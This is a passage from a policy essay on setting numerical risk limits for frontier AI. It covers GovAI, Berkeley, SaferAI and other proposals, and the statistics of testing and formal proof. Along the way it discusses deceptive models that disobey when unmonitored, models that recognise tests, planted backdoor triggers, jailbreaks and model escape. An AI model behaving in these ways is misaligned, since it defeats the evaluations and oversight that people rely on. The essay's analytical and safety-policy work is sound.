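Another objection is that setting a risk threshold requires someone to say how many expected deaths are acceptable, a moral question on which reasonable people will disagree. But a company that releases a dangerous model has already decided, in effect, that the risk is acceptable. The disagreement is a good reason to take that decision away from companies, but a weaker reason to leave the limit unstated.

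Companies might also, deliberately or not, produce low estimates that keep them under the limit. Most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed shared this concern. Companies can game capability tests too, for example by making little effort to bring out what a model can do. But an outsider with access to the model can rerun those tests, while a risk estimate may depend on judgements that can't be checked this way. This is therefore a stronger objection to direct use than to indirect use, and any direct use would need outside reviewers.

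*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different dangers. Companies could reduce this problem by reporting ranges and assumptions. A company might also stop reducing risk once it meets the limit, unless the regulator adds a rule like Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

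### What GovAI recommends, and who should decide

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions primarily on the capability thresholds. Companies can also compare risk estimates directly with the risk thresholds, but the comparison should inform decisions, not determine them. If estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct role in decisions.

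Koessler and colleagues advise companies about their own decisions and do not propose making them submit a probability to anyone. They do want regulators to explore risk thresholds, because they consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limit. A drafter can cite the paper to support a public limit on risk, but not to support compulsory filing.

Experts seem broadly sympathetic to risk thresholds. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take a survey in late 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that a company should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold scored 1.49, among the highest of 98 statements. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest. But the experts didn't want governments to set them alone either (−0.42).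 These results are compatible with GovAI's position if a regulator consults widely and then makes the final decision.

Respondents from the private sector were neutral on average (−0.08) about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, while the others were mildly in favour (0.70). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so their average comes from few people. Almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and the paper acknowledges that this may have made them seem desirable.

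### Choosing the level

A limit has to name the harms it covers. The Frontier Model Forum's members concentrate on sudden, very large ones. For comparison, the Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) use a much wider definition in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley. Their eight categories include discrimination, toxic content and mass unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They argue that a narrow focus on spectacular misuse lets companies avoid responsibility for harms that build up slowly.

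Risks are harder to add up when the list covers more kinds of harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that no one has settled how to combine economic losses, deaths and violations of rights into one judgement about a model, or whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. This favours limiting a requirement for numeric estimates to a short list of harms that share a unit, such as deaths or dollars, and covering other harms with separate rules.

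Raman and colleagues note that GovAI advises setting a stricter limit when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period. For example, if society would accept a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and a company has analysed only one of ten equally likely scenarios, the limit for that scenario should be 1 in 10,000 a year.

A model's benefits make it harder to set a limit. A model that speeds up drug discovery might justify some extra risk, but many of the abilities that help with drugs also help with weapons. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but below that level they want regulators to explain how to weigh risks against benefits. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is adequate for this, because it deals poorly with deep uncertainty and with harms that have no price. Fairness is a reason not to let the company do the weighing,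 since it collects much of the benefit while strangers bear most of the risk.

A regulator could ignore the cost of safeguards when the risk is above a fixed limit and consider it when the risk is below, as the British nuclear regulator does. How quickly society can defend itself also matters. Raman and colleagues suggest a stricter limit for biological and chemical weapons than for hacking, because software patches are usually quicker and cheaper than physical defences.

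Whether a model passes can depend on how the regulator treats uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 0.01 percentage points, and a company's estimate is 0.006 with a plausible range from 0.001 to 0.03. The model passes if the regulator uses the central estimate and fails if it uses the top of the range. Raman and colleagues mention both options and say that a range overlapping the limit should lead to more testing. Using the top of the range gives companies a reason to reduce their uncertainty, but also to report ranges that are too narrow.

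Estimates for rare disasters can span an enormous range. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that laboratory accidents could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. That is a 23-fold range, and critics contested even those figures. A regulator could instead build a safety margin into the limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one, to allow for possibilities such as a model improving after its assessment or users switching off its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out.

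### Total or marginal risk

The remaining choice is whether to limit the total risk or only the marginal risk that a model adds to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues write that safety analysts in older industries usually estimate the risk before and after safeguards and compare it with a fixed criterion. Frontier developers increasingly use marginal risk. This approach has some precedent in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

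Marginal risk is often easier to estimate than total risk because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. Analysts may be able to say that a model makes an attack somewhat more likely without being able to say how likely the attack is. For misuse, they can use past attacks to estimate what the risk would be without AI, then adjust that estimate for AI's effect, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does. This doesn't work for loss of control of an AI system, because there is no pre-AI record to start from.

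The choice of baseline is a problem. The possible baselines Ziosi and colleagues list are human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies do not consistently specify whether the baseline includes modern AI. Even when the baseline is clear, the measurement may be missing. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

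Risk can build up quickly if the baseline moves with each new model. Suppose each model may add up to 10% to the risk that existing models pose. Seven models could almost double the risk, and 25 could increase it more than tenfold, without any of them exceeding the limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", but it also sees problems with a fixed baseline. A company that sticks to one could fall behind less careful rivals, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

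Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, another GovAI publication, found that at least six companies referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication, in the frameworks then in force:

| Company and date of framework | How other models could enter the assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
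| OpenAI, April 2025 | It might adjust its safeguards if a rival's highly capable model lacked comparable ones, provided this did not meaningfully raise overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It might adjust security levels if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | It considered whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
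| Microsoft, February 2025 | It compared its model with available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It looked for a "material" improvement over public research and existing tools |

OpenAI and Anthropic argued that strict safeguards achieve little when a rival offers a similar model without them. Both promised to stay more protective than that rival. (Anthropic has since replaced its policy.) The argument is plausible for a single dangerous recipe, because an attacker needs only one source.

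Williams and colleagues think a company often cannot justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to a rival's weaker ones. They remark that an aviation regulator would hardly let a manufacturer cut safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. The company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. It may lack the information to establish any of these. Accidents such as bad medical advice also become more common as more people use poorly protected models, and attackers can combine two models with different strengths. If several companies have a rule allowing them to lower safeguards when a rival does, one careless release could lead all of them to do so at once.

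A rule could require developers to estimate both the increase in risk since a fixed date and the increase over models already on sale. The first estimate would reveal a gradual build-up of risk, and the second would show how much risk could be avoided by withholding the new model. Only the first can support a limit on the combined risk from all developers, and only a regulator is likely to see enough of their estimates to apply that limit.

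### Berkeley's recommended thresholds

Raman and colleagues also object to using other models as the only baseline. They single out open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot withdraw, and say that justifying each release by comparing it with the previous one is bad risk management. For weapons risks, they would compare a model with sources such as the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals.

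They aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety. Most of their recommendations are expressed in words rather than numbers. In cyber operations, for example, a model exceeds the threshold if it can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) later offered a way to develop measurable indicators in this area instead of a single definitive limit.

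The numbers are in the case studies, which Raman and colleagues present as illustrations. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model poses an intolerable risk if, at any stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points;
- improves the accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of an attack plan by at least 25 percentage points;
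- takes a non-expert halfway to expert level, if that is a gain of at least 10 percentage points.

Evaluators would measure this by giving some participants access to both the model and the internet and others access to only the internet, then having experts rate their plans. Raman and colleagues set the limit at a "substantial" increase to leave a margin before a "severe" one, which they equate with bringing a non-expert up to expert level.

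Whether 25 points is cautious depends on the rest of the attack. In the earlier example, a model that raised the chance of growing the pathogen from 5% to 30% would just reach the threshold, but it would raise the yearly risk of an attack from 0.05% to 0.3%, 25 times the increase the invented limit allowed. A model that added just under 25 points at each of the three stages would not reach the threshold, yet it could make a successful attack up to 47 times as likely. Raman and colleagues tell evaluators to consider how capabilities interact, but the numerical test doesn't account for these interactions. It also leaves out how often anyone attempts an attack, so it sets a threshold for capability rather than a limit on risk.

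Their other figure concerns models that deceive their evaluators. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned. They are less confident in this threshold, partly because a deceptive model could answer at random. The threshold may also be too low to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones, since *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests.

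Raman and colleagues go further than GovAI in assigning responsibilities. They hold developers responsible for estimating the risk of single catastrophic events, and they want governments to set the acceptable severity of harm because companies cannot be trusted to do it alone. Developers should report the risks they document and their decisions, but the report could go to an internal review board instead of a regulator, so this proposal doesn't require developers to file a probability with the government either. But it would make developers prove that a model stays within the limit, instead of waiting for someone else to show that it doesn't.

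## Making permission depend on a demonstrated level of risk

GovAI would let a risk estimate inform a company's decision, but other researchers would prohibit a developer from building or releasing certain models until it had shown that the risk was below a stated level.

If a developer must demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing it, a model whose risk is unknown can't be released, whereas it could be if the regulator had to prove danger before intervening. The developer is also better placed to assess the risk, since it has the model, the test results and the staff who trained it. In a statement to the US Senate, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the onus should be on developers to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators.

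### What a developer would have to show

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct version of this idea. It would require developers of high-risk AI to present a positive case that their activities keep risks below set limits. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The regulator would choose the categories of risk, set a limit for each and judge the evidence. The limits below are only illustrations.

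| Limit | Risks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, other major threats to national security, widespread loss of control |
| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread discrimination, misinformation that threatens democratic institutions or national security |
| 1 in 1,000 | Unprecedented concentration of power, unexpected economic shock |

Wasil and colleagues don't give a time period for these probabilities, and a legal limit would need one. They write that a developer must keep the risk from its own practices below the limit, which suggests that each developer has its own limit. Ten developers at the limit for loss of control could then together create a risk of about 1 in 10,000. If that is a yearly figure, it adds up to about 1% over a century. The table also lists the same limit for a cyberattack that threatens national security as for a loss of control that might end in human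 extinction.

The developer could present evidence about the model's behaviour. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps train a model by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether the model learned to do the task correctly or only to give answers that look right to a novice. The developer could also present evidence from the model's internal workings. For example, testers could prepare 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, though some of the models secretly disregard instructions when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them. The developer would have to identify those models by examining their internals. Wasil and colleagues would also accept mathematical proofs about how developers built a system, and evidence about the company, including how well it protects the model from theft, how its staff treat safety concerns, and whether it could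 shut a model down in an emergency.

Wasil and colleagues don't explain how a regulator would turn this evidence into a probability, and the test with 100 models shows how hard that would be. Suppose all 100 were deceptive and the developer caught every one. By the usual statistical standards, this would show only that its method misses fewer than about 3% of such models. To reach 1 in 100,000, the developer would need other evidence that lowers the estimated risk another 3,000-fold, for example evidence that its training very rarely produces a deceptive model. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence needs new research. In 2024, they knew of no case in which studying a model's internals in detail had produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for its safety.

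### Russell's ceiling

Russell has proposed a far stricter limit for the risk of losing control of AI. In a comment for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, he asked for proof that the companies can reduce the yearly risk to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". According to Euronews (2025), independent analysts found that none of the companies had a testable plan for keeping highly capable AI under human control.

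Russell gets his figure by comparing extinction with a nuclear meltdown. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports Russell's argument that society accepts a yearly meltdown risk of 1 in a million because the benefit is clear and the safeguards are quantifiable, and that it might accept an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million. In a 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell started from a meltdown risk of 1 in ten million and arrived at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. Across the two versions, extinction has to be 10 to 100 times less likely than a meltdown, which is a moral judgement that Russell doesn't derive from anything else.

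His starting points are also stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If the limit for extinction were a hundred times lower than that benchmark, it would be 1 in a million.

Limits on individual risk give the ceiling better support. A 1 in 100 million yearly chance of human extinction adds 1 in 100 million to everyone's yearly risk of death. The British nuclear regulator considers a yearly individual risk below 1 in 1 million broadly acceptable, so Russell's ceiling is a hundred times stricter. The extra margin is easy to defend, because extinction would leave no survivors and no later generations, but it is hard to say how large the margin should be. The old Dutch limit for chemical plants required accidents ten times as deadly to be a hundred times rarer. Extended to eight billion deaths, that limit would allow one such event in about 60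 billion trillion years.

Russell contrasts his ceiling with the much higher risks that AI executives have mentioned. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, and Google's Sundar Pichai has said 10%. In Koch's account, Russell concludes that the industry misses the target by a factor of ten million, but in the interview Russell puts the factor at 100,000 to a million. The executives' figures are informal guesses with no stated period, so nobody can compare them directly with a yearly limit. A 10% risk spread evenly over twenty years would be about 0.5% a year, or 500,000 times the ceiling.

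Russell wants the limit to depend on the harm. According to *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, Stellar Moments' summary of one of his talks, he thinks it might be acceptable for AI to impersonate a human once a month. He also wants regulators to approve systems before release instead of fining companies after harm occurs. For extinction there is no real alternative, because fines could not be imposed afterward.

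### Tegmark's Compton constant

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on companies trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to calculate the probability that they will lose control of it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, and his own estimate of it was 90%. He thinks several companies should agree on a standard method and each do the calculation, which he expects would create political pressure to act on the results, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. Tegmark is asking for an estimate, so a regulator would have to set a limit on the probability before permission could depend on it.

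The name refers to Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who led the American atomic bomb project. Before the first test in July 1945, some of the project's scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Compton discussed this with the writer Pearl Buck in 1959, and later accounts disagree about the figure he gave her. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes a rule that the project should go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and co-authors, calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as three in 100,000, which is 90 times the one in Scientific American.

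When another physicist repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical physicists, replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. If he was right, the scientists could go ahead because they understood the physics, and any small remaining probability was mainly the chance that they had made a mistake. AI developers have no comparable theory of how their models behave. The story supports refusing to proceed without a convincing argument, but it gives little reason to expect that argument to produce a reliable number.

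Tegmark and his co-authors also point out that the Compton constant covers only one attempt to keep a system under control, so the total risk depends on how often such attempts occur. If each has a 1% chance of failing and there are ten a year, the chance of still being in control after ten years is 37%. Developers required to report the constant would therefore also have to report how many attempts they expect to make.

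### Three million trials without a failure

A developer that has to show a probability below 1 in a million might try to do it by testing. If each trial has a 1 in a million chance of failure, the chance of getting through n trials without one is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

A developer needs about three million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in a million with 95% confidence. A system that failed at that rate would have a 5% chance of getting through that many trials without failing. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed without a failure is three divided by the maximum failure rate allowed, so the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues use as an illustration would require about 300,000.

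*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The evidence supports that conclusion, but with only about 63% confidence. Reaching 95% would take three million miles without an intervention. A car company can drive that far, and it can survive a failed trial, because the test driver takes over or, at worst, the car crashes.

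A catastrophe is different because a realistic trial could cause the disaster it is meant to rule out. Developers can instead test a model in an isolated environment, but then they have to show that it would behave the same way outside. This is hard because frontier models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass three million trials and still fail as soon as it is deployed.

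Russell's ceiling would be even harder to demonstrate. Because it is a yearly probability, the developer would need about 300 million years of operation without a loss of control. A million copies running for 300 years would add up to that total, but copies of the same model share the same flaws, so they are closer to one trial than to a million. Companies also replace their models every few months, and an old model's record is weak evidence of the safety of a more capable one.

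Attackers are another difficulty, because the calculation assumes that the trials resemble the situations the model will meet later, and attackers look for situations that nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite research on hidden triggers that a malicious insider could plant to make a model misbehave, and that are extremely hard for testers to find for cryptographic reasons.

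Testing is more useful for the parts of a system. About 3,000 trials of each of two safeguards without a failure would support a limit of 1 missed request in 1,000 for each and, if they fail independently, 1 in a million for the pair. But a shared weakness, like the shared power supply in the reactor example, would invalidate the combined figure. If 1 request in 10,000 is worded in a way that gets past both safeguards, the true failure rate is about a hundred times higher than calculated. Two filters trained on similar data may well share such a weakness.

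### Guarantees from a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. Their paper, which Russell and Tegmark co-wrote, proposes replacing most of the trials with mathematical proof. They want developers above some threshold of risk or capability to bear the burden of proof, but they do not set a numerical limit or draft a legal duty.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee, which has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and ideally the public would have a say in it. A *verifier* is a program that calculates how well the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on how often the system will fail.

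Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that makes DNA to order, with an AI system that decides which orders to accept. The figures here are invented. The world model describes which genetic sequences could produce a dangerous pathogen. The specification is that the machine must not make one, and the regulator accepts at most a 1 in a million chance a year that it does. Biologists disagree about some sequences, so the world model contains three versions of the biology. The verifier checks the AI system against each version and finds yearly risks of at most 1 in 10 million, 1 in 5 million and 1 in 2 million. Since even the highest of these is within the limit, the regulator can approve the machine without knowing which biologists are right.

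In the formal definition, the world model can likewise assign a set of probability distributions to the results of an action when the modellers are too uncertain to choose one. The system passes if the verifier's result falls in a range that the regulator permits.

Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options on scales from which these are examples:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
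|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | Models formally derived from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A complete description of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated attacks that make use of the system's internal states | A proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

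Engineers already do much of this for narrow systems. They can prove that a robot will avoid collisions under stated assumptions, or that a controller will keep a machine within a safe range. They have also verified medical-device software, and they have used AI to translate simple programs between programming languages with a proof that both versions do the same thing.

No frontier general-purpose model had such a guarantee by late 2026. Even Anthropic's much less demanding argument had not satisfied METR. AI systems have become far better at mathematical proof since 2024, which should make verifiers easier to build. But a proof's usefulness depends on the statement it proves, and a useful statement about a chatbot is very hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person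 and the situation, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to determine what the chatbot believes.

People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving the system safe in every case. This works well if the list is short. A list for a chatbot with millions of users would have to include people who follow bad instructions and people who set out to cause harm, and perhaps only a system that says almost nothing could be proved safe with all of them.

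Errors in the world model limit how strong any guarantee can be. Suppose the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A system that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. To guarantee Russell's 1 in 100 million in this way, ε would have to be below about 1 in 50 trillion. No experiment could confirm a figure that small, so the developer would face the problem of the three million trials again, for the world model instead of the AI system.

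### If nobody can meet the limit

Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer a guarantee to a company's general assurance, but it doesn't show that the guarantee can be strong enough.

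They also argue that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a verifier has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker needs only one. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't inspect, and a system that understands the world badly could still cause some disasters.

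Their more practical answer is to guarantee less. A developer could seek approval for a short period and renew it, so the proof would not have to cover the distant future. The developer could also monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup when they appear. These measures would reduce the risk, but the developer would still have to show that the monitor would detect errors in time.

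Russell rejects building a system first and testing its safety afterwards. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he compares this to being handed an alien spaceship and told to make it safe. He wants researchers to design systems that are safe by construction, and cites aviation and nuclear power as examples. Those industries do show that design rules can replace a measurement that can't be made, as they do for aircraft software. But they also test heavily, and they had accidents to learn from. Bridge engineers, too, could study collapses. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Even 0.4% per decade is about 1 in 2,500 a year, far above any of the limits proposed for AI catastrophes.

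For now, a requirement to prove that the risk is below 1 in a million would effectively ban the models it covers. Russell would probably accept that, since he describes current systems as far "too dangerous to allow". Supporters of a moratorium can openly defend the limit as a ban. But anyone who expects companies to comply and continue their work needs either a limit that available evidence could support or a regulator with the discretion to accept weaker evidence. With that discretion, the decision would depend on the regulator's judgement rather than on the number.

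A drafter could also demand strict proof only where it is feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that provably block logins without the right credentials, and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places or that their operators can switch off remotely. A regulator could require these safeguards without an estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe. The safeguards would make some routes to disaster harder, but the developer still couldn't say how much the total risk had fallen.

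## SaferAI's framework: from a risk limit to measurable triggers

Engineers training a model can measure its score on a hacking test or how often its safeguards fail, but not its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. In February 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which describes how to translate a limit on risk into limits on quantities that developers can measure. GovAI similarly advises deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit, but SaferAI's framework adds a separate threshold for safeguards.

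The framework recommends that developers state the probability of harm they are willing to accept, but it does not call for them to report that figure to a regulator.

### Identifying the risks

A developer starts with published lists of AI risks. It may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must document the reason. It then looks for unlisted risks through open-ended red teaming, in which internal and outside testers probe the model without limiting themselves to particular kinds of harm. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A user could give such a model a document containing knowledge about biological weapons that it didn't learn in training. Analysts who had assumed that the model could help only with what it learned in training would then have to revise their estimate.

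For each serious risk, the developer works out step by step how the model could lead to harm. One step might be a criminal group using the model to find a flaw in a company's software. Since nobody can model every scenario, the developer concentrates on the most severe and most probable ones. (SaferAI has since built detailed models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.)

### Two ways to state the limit

Next, the developer sets a risk threshold. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than a given chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a harmful event in words and limit its probability, which the developer still needs to estimate. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

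The preferred form could mean a limit on expected loss or a limit on the probability of losing at least a given amount. A limit on expected loss would treat a 1% annual chance of losing $500 million the same as a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of losing $500 billion, because both give an expected loss of $5 million a year. A 1% limit on the annual chance of losing $500 million or more would allow a 0.9% chance of losing $500 billion. A regulator could avoid both problems by limiting the probability at several levels of severity, as the old Dutch curve for chemical plants did.

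The limit also has to specify whether it covers a single incident or a year's total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A single $500 million attack would be hard to miss, but an extra $500 million spread over thousands of small frauds would be 0.1% of that total, and nobody could detect it.

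The verbal form needs similar care. "Damage to critical infrastructure" could mean an hour's outage at one waterworks or the collapse of a national grid. A 10% yearly chance, if it stayed constant, would mean a 65% chance of at least one occurrence over a decade.

### How the limit, the KRI and the KCI fit together

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of danger, and a key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well safeguards work. Campos and colleagues set KRI and KCI thresholds in pairs, so that if a model reaches a KRI threshold, its safeguards must meet the matching KCI threshold. Any two of the risk limit, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. For example, once a developer has set the risk limit and the KRI threshold, it can work out the KCI threshold.

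In an example that SaferAI calls fictional, a model solves 60% of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The developer must then protect the model to security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. At level 3 of this five-level scale from the think tank RAND, a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing its model.

Campos and colleagues don't show the calculation that would connect these figures. The version below is invented except for the 60%, the security level and the limit.

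Suppose experts judge that if criminals had unrestricted use of a model that scores 60%, there would be a 10% chance each year of an attack that cost at least $500 million and would not otherwise have happened. At security level 3, there is a 4% chance each year that criminals steal the model, so theft contributes 4% of 10%, or 0.4%, to the yearly risk. Under a 1% limit, that leaves 0.6% for criminals who use the company's public service. If the risk falls in proportion to the share of these criminals whom the safeguards stop, the safeguards have to stop 94% of them, because the remaining 6% contribute 6% of 10%, or 0.6%.

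With the same security, more capable models would need these safeguards:

| Cybench score | Yearly risk with unrestricted use | Yearly risk from theft | Share of criminals the public service must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.4% | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 90% | 30% | 1.2% | Even 100% would not be enough |

At 90%, theft alone takes the risk over the limit. Campos and colleagues would require the developer to pause development until its safeguards were good enough.

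The developer can also start from its safeguards. Few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so Campos and colleagues expect developers mostly to treat the ones they have as fixed and limit the model's capabilities instead. A developer at security level 3 that can stop only 94% of criminals should not let the model's score rise above 60%. If the score reaches 80% anyway, the yearly risk is 2%, and the developer has in effect doubled its risk limit.

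An earlier SaferAI post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, describes how a typical argument about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient reveals such an unstated limit. One person worries about a threat that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and considers that acceptable. They disagree about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model will settle.

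A developer with several safeguards can make up for a weaker one by strengthening another. In the example, if better security cut the yearly chance of theft from 4% to 1%, the public service would need to stop 91% of criminals instead of 94%. A rule that set a minimum for each safeguard would forbid some combinations that are just as safe.

Campos and colleagues compare the risk limit to a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. A company that wants its model to be good at coding might allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks, which leaves less for other harms. Because their framework defines the limit as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, a regulator would also have to divide it among companies.

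### Choosing the indicators

A score on an ordinary benchmark has no fixed relation to harm, so Campos and colleagues suggest starting with a specific harm and designing the benchmark around it. For example, a survey could ask experts which tasks a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points, and those tasks would make up the benchmark.

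Even a well-designed test goes out of date. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task the company gave it, so a 60% trigger can no longer distinguish one leading model from another. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that fixed hacking tests in general no longer capture how frontier systems behave in realistic environments. A law would therefore do better to set the risk limit and leave the tests to guidance that a regulator can revise quickly.

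Campos and colleagues also want developers to monitor key risk indicators (KRIs) outside the company, such as criminals' use of language models, because the risk can rise even if the model's score stays the same.

SaferAI proposes key control indicators (KCIs) for three kinds of safeguard. Containment stops people from stealing the model and the model from escaping. If no finer measure exists, its indicator can be a security level, provided that outsiders audit it. Deployment safeguards prevent misuse and accidents once people are using the model. Their indicator could be the monthly number of jailbreaks, which are interactions in which a user gets around the safeguards. Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so.

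The jailbreak indicator needs a precise definition. The paper treats the monthly number of jailbroken interactions as a KCI, but in a post introducing the framework, SaferAI lists the percentage of jailbroken interactions as a KRI. If the safeguards failed half as often while use of the model quadrupled, the percentage would halve, reflecting the better safeguards, even though the number, which is more closely tied to the harm, would double.

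For assurance, Campos and colleagues suggest measuring the share of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer. This share seems hard to convert into a probability of harm, since the danger might lie in the components nobody understands. They acknowledge that, as of early 2025, no assurance process could provide strong guarantees for large language models.

Evidence about other safeguards is also thin. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many are recent and some have no sustained record of real-world use. Errors in estimating how well safeguards work can greatly change the risk estimate. If the safeguards in the example stopped 88% of criminals instead of 94%, the total yearly risk at a 60% score would be 1.6% instead of 1%.

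SaferAI also acknowledges that its framework is simplified, because the required safeguards should depend on how a company releases a model and how many copies could run, as well as on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues account for the type of release by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for a model that anyone can download. Their figures for cyberattacks are only illustrations, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to support any figure.

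### Why most of the work comes before training

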